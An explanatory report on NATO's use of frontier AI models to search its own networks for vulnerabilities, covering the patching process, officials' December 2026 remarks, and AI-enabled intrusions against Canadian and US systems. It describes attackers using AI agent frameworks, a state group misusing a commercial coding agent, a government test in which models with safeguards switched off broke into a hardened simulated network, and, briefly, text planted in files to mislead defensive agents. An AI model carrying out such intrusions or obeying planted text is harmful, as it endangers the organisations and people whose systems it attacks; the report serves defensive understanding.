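# NATO's use of AI to find weaknesses in its own networks

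## Background: NATO's own networks, who defends them, and how a vulnerability is found and fixed

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. Its members supply most of its armed forces, but the alliance also has a headquarters in Brussels, military commands and several agencies. These bodies use their own computer networks for email, planning, intelligence and directing operations. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2026) reported on 2 December that NATO now uses AI to hunt for weaknesses in its own systems.

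### NATO's own networks and those of its members

NATO documents call the alliance's headquarters, commands and agencies the NATO Enterprise. NATO defends the Enterprise's networks, but each ally "is responsible for its own cyber defences" (NATO, 2017), so Germany, for example, is responsible for the German army's computers. The Alliance Digital Strategy, which NATO (2026) published in January, keeps this division. It requires NATO's own bodies to work towards its goals and apply its principles, but only advises member governments to do so. The strategy becomes binding on a member once that member joins a federated network, which several countries and NATO form by linking their systems for consultation or an operation.

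A search of NATO's own networks therefore covers only a small part of the computers on which the alliance's armed forces depend. It still matters to every member, because members put their own plans and intelligence into the shared systems. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which builds, runs and defends those systems, warns on its *Cyber Defence* page that a single breach could endanger public safety and collective defence, but cites no incident. Members also connect their networks to one another, and in 2016 they signed a Cyber Defence Pledge. According to the Polish news site Defence24, the reasoning behind the pledge was that the alliance is only as strong as its weakest link.

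Attackers have long looked for ways around the boundary of NATO's protected networks. In 2016 NATO dealt with an average of 500 incidents a month, about 60% more than the year before, and in 2017 its experts saw more attacks on personal devices and on NATO-related networks outside its protection. In November 2026 the alliance said that its ability to communicate and move forces relies increasingly on commercial digital infrastructure beyond military control, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026). Searching NATO's own systems for weaknesses, however thoroughly, would not remove that exposure.

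Inside the boundary, the networks are becoming fewer and larger. According to NCIA's annual report for 2025, the agency is merging several networks for information classified NATO Secret into one, which will serve 32 NATO sites (not the 32 member countries). It plans final acceptance of the system for the end of 2027. A single network gives defenders fewer set-ups to keep track of, but a flaw in a component that all the sites share could expose all of them at once, so the shared components are the obvious place to search first.

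### Who does what

NCIA does the hands-on work. Its costs were about €1.26 billion in 2025. It recovers them by charging the bodies that use its services and makes no profit. Dylan Browne became its general manager in December 2025 (NCIA, 2025). The agency is reorganising and expects the new structure to take full effect in 2027 (NCIA, 2026).

Within NCIA, the NATO Cyber Security Centre in Mons, Belgium, monitors the networks around the clock and responds to attacks. The centre supports every network that NCIA manages and considers other requests case by case, according to NCIA's *NATO Cyber Security Centre* page. In 2017 NATO described a body with the same job at the same site as the NATO Computer Incident Response Capability. NCIA (2025) still listed the two names side by side, so either may appear in NATO documents.

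The headquarters in Brussels is responsible for policy. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe has been Assistant Secretary General for Cyber and Digital Transformation since September 2024. NATO's *Jean Charles Ellermann-Kingombe* page describes the post as the Secretary General's primary adviser on technological challenges, cyber defence and hybrid threats (hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage or disinformation). According to NATO's *Ecosystem*, an online guide to the alliance's bodies, headquarters staff also coordinate vulnerability testing, while bodies outside the headquarters run and secure the networks. A statement that "NATO" tests its systems could therefore refer to either group, or to both working together.

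The main military user of these networks is Allied Command Operations, which plans and carries out NATO's operations and relies on the agency for secure communications, according to NCIA (2026). Its headquarters, SHAPE, is also in Mons and has a deputy chief of staff for cyberspace and a Cyberspace Operations Centre. The centre tells commanders what is happening on the networks during operations and coordinates NATO's own military activity there. If a flaw forces a choice between shutting a system down and leaving it open to attack, these staff can say how a shutdown would affect an operation.

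A newer body, the NATO Integrated Cyber Defence Centre, is meant to bring these groups closer together. James Appathurai, then NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for innovation, hybrid and cyber, explained the plan in The Record's *NATO to launch new cyber center to contest cyberspace 'at all times'* (2024). Civilian, military and industry experts would sit together in Mons and give NATO's top commander in Europe a constant view of NATO's networks, and of any others where an incident could disrupt military operations. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes a plan to develop the existing Cyber Security Centre into the integrated one by 2028. But a Dutch security network that met the new centre's staff in May 2026 described it, in Security Delta's *NATO Integrated Cyber Defence Centre (NICC) Visits HSD Campus for Inspiring Exchange* (2026), as a newly established unit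 that coordinates existing bodies and does not replace them. If the Dutch account is right, NCIA is still responsible for repairing NATO's networks.

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, Estonia, does research, training and exercises, but does not run or defend NATO's networks. Each year it organises Locked Shields, a live cyber defence exercise that drew nearly 4,000 participants in April 2026. A NATO team took part with Norway and Iceland, according to NCIA's *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026).

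### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set up a system, that an attacker could use. In an invented example, NATO has bought a mail server program from a commercial company, and the code that reads calendar invitations contains a mistake. Each invitation includes a number for the length of its title. The program sets aside 256 bytes of memory for the title, then copies in that number of bytes without checking that they fit. Ordinary titles fit, but a title of 5,000 bytes overflows into neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the next instruction the processor will run.

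At first the invitation only crashes the server. To make the server run their own commands instead, an attacker has to work out which bytes to put where in the invitation and get past the protections that modern operating systems place around memory. An invitation that does this is called an exploit, a working way to use the vulnerability to attack a system. Many vulnerabilities are never turned into exploits, which is one reason the number of flaws is a poor measure of danger.

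Suppose a defender at NATO notices the crash first. The next step is triage, sorting reported flaws into real and false, urgent and minor. Someone has to reproduce the crash, find its cause and judge whether an outsider could trigger it. Anyone who can send NATO an email could trigger this one, so it gets top priority. But there may be many reports to check, and the false ones take up the time of the same few experts. Triage is the first step where defenders lose time, and a tool that produces reports faster than people can check them makes the delay worse.

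NATO then has to tell the company that makes the server, because only the company can change the program. NATO will usually depend on an outside company in this way, because under the Alliance Digital Strategy it should first adopt what it or its members already own, then buy ready-made products, and build something new only as a last resort. The report to the company must be protected, since a list of unrepaired flaws would help an attacker. The Cyber Security Centre requires encryption whenever details of known vulnerabilities and their locations cross an unsecured network. The company must reproduce the problem, write a correction and check that the correction breaks nothing for its other customers. Meanwhile, NATO can press the company to hurry and can limit the damage, for instance by blocking calendar invitations from outside.

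The result is a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The company usually publishes it with a notice and a CVE number, a public identifier that lets people confirm they mean the same flaw. Since August 2026 the Cyber Security Centre has been able to assign CVE numbers itself to eligible vulnerabilities within the NATO Enterprise, as NCIA (2026) announced. The CVE catalogue covers publicly disclosed flaws. Those that NATO repairs in private need not appear there, so the catalogue would be a poor measure of how many it finds.

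Publishing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old program with the new one, see which lines changed, and work out the mistake. Every server without the patch is then in more danger than before, and NATO has only begun its own part of the work.

NATO has to find every copy of the vulnerable program, including any on a forgotten test machine. This is hard at NATO's scale. Its agency, NCIA, processed or procured nearly 472,000 pieces of equipment in 2025 and completed 97% of its information technology inventory that year. A separate project to track equipment, settings, patches and vulnerabilities was still being implemented throughout 2025, and NCIA was still working to get the supplier to meet its requirements.

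Administrators then try the patch on a copy of the system, because a patch that stops email can do as much harm as an attack. Installing it usually means restarting the system at a time when users can do without the service. NCIA's target for overall service availability is 99.5%, and in 2025 it achieved 99.83%. For a single service running all year, the target would allow about 44 hours of interruption. That is enough for many restarts if planned maintenance counts against it, but few commanders would want one during an operation. For machines on classified networks with no link to the internet, someone also has to carry the patch across by an approved route.

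Finally, someone checks that every machine is running the new version. An installation can fail without anyone noticing, and a machine that was switched off during the update will still have the old version when it restarts. Until that check is complete, NATO may still have the vulnerability, even if its reports list it as fixed.

NATO can fix some flaws without waiting for a supplier. If the weakness lies in how NATO set up the server, such as an administrator's account that still has its factory password, NATO can correct it the same afternoon. A faster search brings the quickest benefit for flaws of this kind.

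### How defenders searched before frontier models

The most common tool is the vulnerability scanner. It connects to each machine on a network, identifies the software and its version, and compares them with a list of known flaws and unsafe settings. It can check thousands of machines in a night. It would not have reported the mail server flaw until the company published its notice, but after that it would have found every unpatched copy it could reach. It misses flaws that nobody has yet reported and machines it wasn't set to scan. It also raises false alarms, for example when a supplier has fixed a program without changing its version number.

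Random-input testing, called fuzzing, can find flaws that are not on any list. A program sends the server a stream of malformed invitations and records which ones make it crash. Purely random data rarely gets deep into the software. Suppose the server reads a title only if the invitation starts with the right four-byte code. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so at a thousand attempts a second, random data would take about fifty days on average to pass that check. Testers therefore start from valid invitations and alter them a little at a time, and the better tools keep any altered version that reaches a new part of the program. Fuzzing done this way might well find the overlong title, but it mostly finds mistakes that cause crashes. If the same server let one user open another's mailbox by changing a number in a web address, it would return the wrong mail without any error,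 and an ordinary fuzzer would miss the flaw.

A human tester would be more likely to try that number. Organisations hire penetration testers, specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission and then explain how they got in. They are good at combining small weaknesses. For example, an old password in a shared folder might open a minor account that can read a settings file, and that file might contain the key to the mail server. Each of these weaknesses could look minor in a scanner's report. But a test lasts only days or weeks, covers only the systems named in the contract, and describes them as they were at the time. Testers who find one way in may never look for others. They also need security clearance to test a classified network, which limits the number of people NATO can ask.

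None of these methods involves reading a program from end to end to check that each part does what its author intended. Specialists can do that, and some of the most serious flaws have been found this way, but the work is slow and few people do it well. For much commercial software, the customer never receives the source code, the text its programmers wrote, and has to work from the finished program, which is slower still.

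### Models, agents and tokens

AI models can now do part of this reading. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so a model that was on the frontier in 2024 no longer is. On its own, such a model takes in text, including program code, and produces text in reply. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction. Given the mail server's code, an agent could read the calendar section, write an invitation with an overlong title, send it to a test copy of the server and examine the crash.

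Companies count and bill this work in tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and a page of English comes to several hundred. An agent uses far more tokens than the length of the code would suggest, because it rereads passages, writes out its reasoning and reads the results of each test. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, measured NATO's use of models from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, in tokens per month. This figure measures how much text the models processed, not how many flaws they found or how many of those NATO repaired.

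## What NATO officials said in December 2026

DiMolfetta and Konkel published their report on 2 December in Nextgov/FCW, an American trade publication on government technology. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026) appeared an hour later in a sister publication, Defense One, with the same text but a different summary. In the Nextgov/FCW summary, the alliance was "using AI to hunt for weaknesses in its own systems". In the Defense One summary, "alliance defenders" were using AI to find weaknesses in "their own systems". The first wording points to NATO's own networks, while the second could also cover, for example, a Danish team searching Danish networks.

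Both headlines cite an unnamed official as saying that cyberdefense spending had risen tenfold. The photograph on both sites has "Browne" in its file name, which suggests Dylan Browne, NCIA's general manager. Nextgov/FCW also tagged the article "aws", for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. AWS held its re:Invent conference the same week (Faye, 2026, *AWS re:Invent takeaways*), so the official may have spoken there. But editors choose photographs and tags for many reasons, so these clues are too weak to attribute the words to Browne or to place them at the conference.

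Browne had spoken about AI on the record two weeks earlier, at the opening of NATO Edge, an NCIA event in İzmir, Turkey. According to EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026), he told the audience that NATO's leaders had agreed to adopt advanced AI models. The December reports went further because they described something NATO's defenders were already doing.

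### Ellermann-Kingombe on testing and time

Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, the assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, gave a fuller account under his own name. The news site Rapporteur reported it, and the Russian state broadcaster RT summarised Rapporteur's article on 4 December in *В НАТО оценили рост уязвимости альянса перед кибератаками* (2026). In RT's summary, he recalls that years could once pass between attackers finding a vulnerability and using it, while security staff had weeks or months to repair it. The summary's only direct quotation, roughly translated, is that this interval "could potentially shrink to a few hours, and perhaps even minutes".

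Those are not his exact words, because they were translated through Russian. InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026) reprints a Ukrainian news agency's summary of an article in Harici, a Turkish outlet. It contains the same forecast, including the word "potentially", so the caution is probably Ellermann-Kingombe's own. The match is weaker evidence that he made the remark twice, because Harici and Rapporteur may have drawn on the same interview or briefing.

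RT wrote in its introduction that AI has already cut the time for responding to threats to minutes and has considerably increased NATO's vulnerability. Ellermann-Kingombe was talking about how quickly an attacker might use a flaw, not how quickly NATO responds, and he was describing a possibility. RT is a Russian state outlet with an obvious interest in making NATO look exposed, so the quotation deserves more trust than RT's introduction.

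The two relays also count the time from slightly different moments, RT's from when attackers find the flaw and InternetUA's from when anyone does. If attackers are the first to find the mistake in the invented mail server with the overlong invitation title, no patch exists and NATO has had no warning. When attackers took years to exploit such a discovery, there was a fair chance that somebody honest would find and report the same mistake first. If they need only hours, that chance almost disappears, and NATO's best protection is to have found the flaw earlier. If the time is counted from when the supplier publishes a patch, NATO's protection depends on how fast it can install the patch. An AI search of NATO's own systems mainly helps with flaws that nobody has announced.

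RT's article also reports that over the past year NATO has been introducing advanced AI models to test its own systems and train specialist staff. This is the article's most direct statement about NATO's practice, but it is a paraphrase that RT does not attribute to anyone. It appears between two passages of Ellermann-Kingombe's remarks, so it may come from him or from Rapporteur's own reporting. It agrees with the Nextgov/FCW summary on the main point and favours the narrower reading, in which the systems are NATO's own. It is vaguer than that summary about what the work involves. "Testing" could mean searching for unknown flaws or simulating a break-in to see whether the staff on duty notice. Training staff might mean teaching them to use the models or using the models to play the attacker.

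InternetUA adds that Ellermann-Kingombe named Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as main sources of cyber threats, and said these threats are one reason NATO's yearly spending on cyber defence has grown from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. He could therefore also be the unnamed official in the American headlines. He was justifying the spending as well as describing the danger. Both accounts may be accurate, but an official defending a budget has little reason to dwell on what the tools miss.

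His published remarks on AI in English are fewer and more general. NATO (2026) described its annual Cyber Defence Conference as a discussion of keeping digital systems working when the alliance most needs them. The Brussels Times reported that he referred there, on 18 November, to the "secure use of AI-enabled capabilities", a phrase that could describe almost any use of AI, from translating documents to searching code.

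### Beck on complete protection, and Article 5

Major General Rainer Beck, deputy chief of staff for cyberspace at Allied Command Operations, considers 100% protection in cyberspace impossible, according to RT's paraphrase. Few specialists would disagree, because a search that finds no flaws does not prove there are none, and every new program or changed setting can introduce another. A military command therefore has to plan to operate with some of its systems broken into or switched off, however good the search becomes.

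The officials also raised Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which the members treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. According to InternetUA, Ellermann-Kingombe said a large-scale cyberattack could, in certain circumstances, be grounds for invoking the article. RT attributes the remark to representatives of the alliance in general and notes that they had made it before. NATO's members have held this position since their 2014 summit in Wales. Neither outlet mentions a new threshold for attacks that use AI.

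### The setting: Cyber Coalition 2026

The remarks came as NATO was finishing Cyber Coalition 2026, its largest cyber defence exercise to date, which ran in Estonia from 27 November to 4 December. NATO's press service said about 1,300 cyber defence specialists from 29 of the 32 member countries took part, along with representatives of partner states, according to Николаев (2026) in *НАТО провела крупнейшие в своей истории киберучения*, published by the Russian state news site Vesti. Галкин (2026), in *НАТО провело учения по борьбе с киберугрозами*, gives the same figures and places the exercise in Tallinn.

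The Financial Times reported a higher total of more than 1,800 military and civilian specialists, according to InternetUA's *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026). The two counts may cover different people, since NATO's 1,300 excludes partner states such as Ukraine and may also exclude organisers and civilian experts. The press service's number is the safer one for the size of NATO's own contingent.

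According to the same InternetUA article, the teams practised responding to attacks on systems in their own countries, whereas in earlier years they had defended invented ones. In the scenario, an unnamed opponent launched coordinated attacks on countries in eastern Europe and the Balkans, trying to knock out energy supplies and disrupt aviation and railways. The organisers copied the methods and targets of Russian intelligence services and brought in Ukrainian specialists who had dealt with real attacks of this kind.

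Ellermann-Kingombe called cyberspace one of the main instruments of Russia's hostile activity short of war. As an example, he pointed to the attack on Polish energy and heating plants in December 2025, which Western intelligence services have linked to Turla, a group controlled by Russia's security service, the FSB. He said the attackers began preparing about nine months ahead. Those nine months cover a whole operation, in which attackers choose a target, get in, learn how the plant works and wait. The warning about minutes concerns only one step, turning a known flaw into a way in. Faster exploits would shorten that step but leave much of the rest as slow as before, so defenders who were looking for an intruder would still have months to notice one.

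The exercise is poor evidence about NATO's search for weaknesses in its own systems. According to Николаев, participants practised detecting malicious activity, judging its effect on operations, coordinating a response and restoring what the attack had damaged. All of these tasks come after an attack has begun, and being good at them doesn't imply being good at finding vulnerabilities beforehand.

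### What the statements leave out

The relayed remarks and the American summaries indicate that NATO uses advanced AI models to look for weaknesses in its own systems and has been introducing them for about a year. They do not identify the models or the networks, and they give no results. A network defender could reasonably withhold each of these details, though the reasons are stronger for some than for others.

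One model supplier, OpenAI, is public. Its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, dated 17 November, describes giving NCIA access to "advanced cybersecurity models". InternetUA also lists Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and ESET as partners, but does not say whether any of them supplies a model for this search. It is reasonable to guess that the testing mentioned by RT runs at least partly on OpenAI's models, but no NATO official says so in these accounts. NATO might withhold the model's name because an attacker who knew it could run the same model on the same commercial software, see what it finds and concentrate on the kinds of flaw it overlooks. This is a fairly weak reason, as there are few frontier suppliers and a patient attacker could try all their models. Without the name, outsiders cannot look up how the model did in public tests. "The past year" does not narrow down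 the model much, because a supplier may replace its best model more than once in that time.

NATO has a stronger case for not naming the networks. If it announced that it had searched its email system and public websites, attackers would focus on its other systems. But "its own systems" could mean a public website or the network commanders use to plan operations, and the value of the search depends heavily on which it is. Readers cannot tell whether NATO has used the models on its new shared NATO Secret network.

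Classified networks pose a further difficulty. Customers usually reach a frontier model over the internet, in a data centre owned by the supplier or a cloud company. A classified network may have no internet connection, so NATO would have to install a model inside a closed facility or copy program code out to where the model runs. Either arrangement would create a new target for attackers, because the model's records would list NATO's weak points. NATO therefore has good reason not to describe its arrangement, but without a description outsiders can't tell whether it has begun the hardest part of the job, the work on classified networks, or has so far kept to unclassified ones.

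The number and severity of the flaws the models found are easier to disclose safely. A breakdown by product would help attackers, and a large total might embarrass NATO or its suppliers, but a yearly count of repaired flaws, sorted by severity and without product names, would reveal very little. Without any figures, "finding weaknesses" could mean finding a thousand old passwords and missing updates that an ordinary scanner might have caught, or three previously unknown flaws that would each have let an intruder read operational plans. A comparison with what the older tools found on the same systems would also help.

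The most important missing figure is the share of flaws repaired, which is also one of the most sensitive. If NATO said that it had found 500 serious flaws and fixed 80% of them, an attacker would learn that 100 remained. If it added that repairs took 30 days on average, the attacker would also know roughly how long a newly announced flaw stayed useful. But outsiders who know only that the search takes place cannot tell whether NATO's networks have become safer, or whether reports are piling up faster than NCIA and its suppliers can deal with them.

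Finally, the officials did not describe how much the AI does on its own. It might only read program code and suggest possible mistakes for a person to check, or it might explore a working network, try out attacks and change settings without a person's approval. InternetUA reports that the alliance stresses the need to keep AI systems under human control, but that could mean a person approves every step or only looks at the results once a week. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reported that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise in November. The article appeared nine days before Cyber Coalition began, so this was a different exercise. Mistakes in an exercise can be harmless, but an agent that crashed the mail server on a live network would cause the same disruption as an attacker who did so. NATO may prefer not to give these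 details because an intruder who knew how the agents behaved could disguise an attack as one of their tests, or leave text in a file to mislead them. Without these details, outsiders cannot judge the risk that the search poses to the systems it is meant to protect, or tell who would answer for the damage.

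## The intrusions NATO is answering and the shrinking time to patch

DiMolfetta and Konkel report NATO's search for weaknesses alongside attacks on two of its members. According to their Nextgov/FCW summary, Canadian and American officials are confronting intrusions that involved AI. According to the Defense One version, attackers had used AI in "recent penetrations of U.S., Canadian systems". Neither summary names a target. The Canadian target is easy to identify because the Canadian government had announced the intrusion two days earlier. There are at least nine American candidates, and the evidence that attackers used AI is better for some than for others.

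### Canada's export permit system

On 30 November Canada's Office of the Chief Information Officer announced that it had detected unauthorised activity on government networks over several weeks. The activity "appears to be the result of malicious cyber threat actors using AI-enabled tools", according to the statement quoted in The New Indian Express' *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack* (2026). The office did not list the affected sites, but Anita Anand, the foreign minister, identified one as a portal for permit applications to export controlled goods and technology.

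The breach affected about 4,600 people and organisations and 125,000 documents, according to iNFOnews.ca's *Export data breach affected 4,600 people, organizations and 125,000 documents* (2026). The government confirmed that the attackers had stolen data, according to KGTV's *Canada confirms government data stolen in cyberattack* (2026). Permit applications can reveal which companies make sensitive equipment and who is buying it, so the loss may matter to Canada's allies too. Anand planned to discuss joint responses with the other NATO foreign ministers, according to Xinhua's *Canada says 125,000 government files affected in cyber breach* (2026).

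Xinhua dates the breach to 25 November, but Deccan Chronicle's *Canada Detects AI-Enabled Cyberattack on Government Networks* (2026) gives that as the day the foreign ministry discovered it. If Deccan Chronicle is right, the attackers may already have been inside for some time, and the case doesn't show how fast they worked.

AI's role is also less certain than the headlines suggest. In a statement about government networks in general, the chief information officer said only that the attackers "appear" to have used AI tools, and did not explain what the tools did. Anand called the portal incident only a "cyber security breach". AI probably played some part in it, since she disclosed it alongside the wider statement, but nobody has publicly described that part or named the attackers.

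Bell Canada, a telecommunications company, was more definite about an intrusion into its internal systems. On 17 November it confirmed that an "agentic threat actor" had got in and exposed customers' contact details, account numbers and service tickets, Xinhua reported. The phrase implies that an AI agent carried out at least some of the attack. The American summaries could include this case if they refer to Canadian systems in general, but a report about governments and NATO more likely refers to the Ottawa intrusion.

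### The American breaches

The American half of the summaries is most likely based on an alert issued on 1 December by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the US government's civilian networks. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (CISA, 2026) reports "numerous incidents" in which attackers used AI agents against federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It does not name the victims or describe the damage. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached, according to *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

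Greig lists nine federal bodies that had disclosed breaches in the preceding weeks: the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the CIA, the FBI, the courts, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies. These breaches overlap in time with CISA's alert, but CISA did not say which of them, if any, it meant, so they should not all be counted as AI attacks. The Defense Department's breach falls outside the alert's federal category, which covers only civilian agencies.

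A more specific claim about the CIA and the FBI came after the NATO report. Ancell (2026), in *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach*, reported on 25 November that attackers had hit systems at the Treasury, the CIA, the FBI and the intelligence director's office, and that officials saw no wider attack. Nine days later, American officials told The New York Times that hackers linked to China had probably used an AI tool against government networks, including systems at the CIA and FBI. EconoTimes, in *Report Says Chinese-Linked Hackers Likely Targeted U.S. Government Networks* (2026), relayed this but warned that it could not immediately verify the report and that the significance of the breaches was unclear. The summary in PYMNTS's *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (2026) gives the same attribution, also as "most likely".

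The two accounts can both be true if "no wider attack" meant only that officials had not yet connected the incidents. Officials may also have changed their minds. The public evidence for AI in the CIA and FBI cases is the judgment of officials who spoke to one newspaper, and no one has published an account of what the tool did or what the attackers took. A Nextgov/FCW report that Greig links describes the hacked CIA system as unclassified, which would limit the damage but not make it trivial.

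On 5 December the FBI warned publicly that attackers had used AI in campaigns against several sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The bureau named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. The warning uses "SI", for super intelligence, because a Trump administration executive order requires that term in place of AI, so the term is not a sign of how capable the attackers' tools are.

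In another American case, this one involving the defence industry, Google found that intruders had used an AI hacking tool, which Greig identifies as Cairn, against the aerospace sector (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*). NATO buys most of its technology from companies, so an attacker who cannot enter the alliance's networks may still learn about them from a supplier.

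### What the tools changed

ARTEX and Cairn, the two tools that appear most often in these accounts, are what CISA calls agentic offensive frameworks. An operator describes a goal in ordinary words, and AI agents turn it into commands and carry them out with little further direction. ARTEX is the more common of the two, accounting for about 46% of the infrastructure for such tools that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security identified worldwide (*Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks*, 2026). ARTEX's developer stopped publishing its code on 8 October, but by then people had copied it more than 12,000 times.

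The best-documented campaign is the work of a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940. It used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations to find targets, test passwords and explore the systems it entered, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026). The tool linked existing techniques together and repeated them across many victims. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's programming agent against about thirty organisations, with AI doing 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets in both campaigns, and the Canadian centre stresses that attacks are still not fully autonomous.

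CISA goes further and says that these tools do not change which vulnerabilities attackers target. If that is right, most of the defence is still taking unnecessary systems off the internet, limiting what each account can do, and installing patches promptly, and NATO would need AI mainly to do this familiar work faster. But Greig also cites a report from Amazon that Chinese hackers had allegedly used Cairn to discover a zero-day while breaking into universities in Asia. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch because its supplier doesn't yet know about it, so prompt patching cannot stop this kind of attack, though searching one's own systems might.

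One alleged discovery does not overturn CISA's general picture, but it suggests that the picture may describe the tools as they were in autumn 2026 rather than a lasting limit on what they can do.

Companies that help organisations recover from attacks told Reuters that they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, according to Greig. These companies have a commercial interest in making the threat seem urgent, and their figures count all breaches, not only those that involved AI.

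### Is time to exploitation down to hours?

Ellermann-Kingombe warned that the time to exploitation, the interval between somebody learning of a vulnerability and its first use in an attack, could shrink to hours or minutes. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also found in its November 2026 assessment that AI is shortening this interval and turning cyberattacks into an industry, according to Euronews' *ENISA предупреждает* (2026). This supports the direction of his claim but doesn't establish the size of the change, because a fall from two months to two weeks would fit ENISA's description as well as a fall to two hours.

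In some of the Storm-0940 attacks, less than three hours passed between the choice of a target and administrator-level access to its cloud systems. These were the fastest cases among hundreds of targets. The figure does not show how quickly the attackers exploited a newly discovered flaw, since they may have known about the weakness for years before choosing the target. In some cases there may have been no software flaw to patch, because the tool also tested passwords. The Canadian centre has also written that searching for weaknesses and exploiting them, which once took days or weeks, can now take minutes. That estimate also describes how long the fastest break-ins take, rather than the time since a flaw was discovered.

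Measuring time to exploitation requires two dates for each flaw. The first is usually the day the supplier published a notice or a patch, because outsiders rarely know when an attacker found the flaw. The second is the day defenders first saw an attack using the flaw, which may be long after the first attack. If defenders saw an attack before the supplier published the notice or patch, the interval is negative. Flaws that nobody attacks have no second date, so they are left out of the calculation.

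The average time between a patch and the first attack can mislead badly. In an invented example, attackers first use five flaws 1, 2, 4, 10 and 700 days after the patch. The median, or middle value, is 4 days, but the mean is 143 days, almost entirely because of one attack two years later on a machine without the update. If a researcher had drawn up the list one year after the patches came out, the 700-day case would not have happened yet. The mean would then be about 4 days instead of 143, although no attacker had worked any faster. The median would change much less, from 4 days to 3. Recent flaws always distort comparisons with older ones in this way, because they have not had time to produce long intervals.

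A flaw that attackers secretly exploit before its patch counts as a negative number of days, which lowers the average. If attackers had used a sixth flaw for 200 days before its patch, the mean of the full list would fall from 143 days to 86. A low or negative average may therefore reflect a few long, hidden campaigns rather than a rush to attack after each patch.

Even a good median would give NATO an incomplete picture. If its staff need a week to test and install a patch, attackers would already be using three of the first five flaws before they finished. The share of flaws that attackers use within a day or a week is more useful than any average, provided the total includes flaws that nobody attacks. Ellermann-Kingombe gave no such share, but his claim is credible for some flaws, especially where a published patch shows attackers what to look for. The Canadian figures and ENISA's assessment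 do not show that attacks within hours have become typical.

### A test on a hardened network

The clearest evidence of what attackers could soon do comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), published on 1 December by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. This one imitated a company network with hardened systems and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run that the institute completed, and both did original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

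Models have improved quickly. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on this network. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did. A defender who based patching deadlines on what models could do in the spring would have planned for a much weaker attacker.

Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, so the models could make mistakes, try again and leave traces without consequence. This difference matters most for NATO, whose Cyber Security Centre watches its networks day and night. An error in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, and a real intruder would have to obtain that access some other way. Finally, the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse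 such requests, though this matters least when the attacker is a government that can steal a model or train its own.

Monitoring does seem to help against current tools. The Canadian centre says much of the AI activity is, for now, widespread and noisy enough for skilled defenders to detect, though the centre expects it to become more targeted and harder to see. The test did not measure how quietly the models worked, so it cannot show how many runs an alert team would have stopped.

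Attempts are cheap enough that an attacker could still get past such a team by repeating them. If the defenders stopped 95% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once. At $168 an attempt, that would cost $3,360. Real attempts would not be independent, because defenders who caught the first would look for the next, and attacking a defended network would probably cost more. But even at a hundred times the price, the 20 attempts would cost $336,000, a small sum for an intelligence service.

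The result therefore supports only the conclusion that ordinary hardening no longer guarantees that a frontier model will fail to find a route through a network. It does not establish whether the model could follow that route while a competent defender was watching. NATO can also benefit from the finding, because a model that finds a route into a copy of NATO's network for a few hundred dollars has done the work of an expensive penetration test.

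### The cost of hurrying

Defenders can respond to faster attacks by patching faster. Ellermann-Kingombe told the Polish broadcaster TVP World that they need to get from identifying a vulnerability to patching it "within maybe minutes". Minutes may be enough to fix a weak setting on one server, but for most software that would leave no time for testing, and an untested patch can itself cause an outage.

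A run of failures at American organisations in November made this risk more concrete. Between the 11th and 17th, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government systems. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

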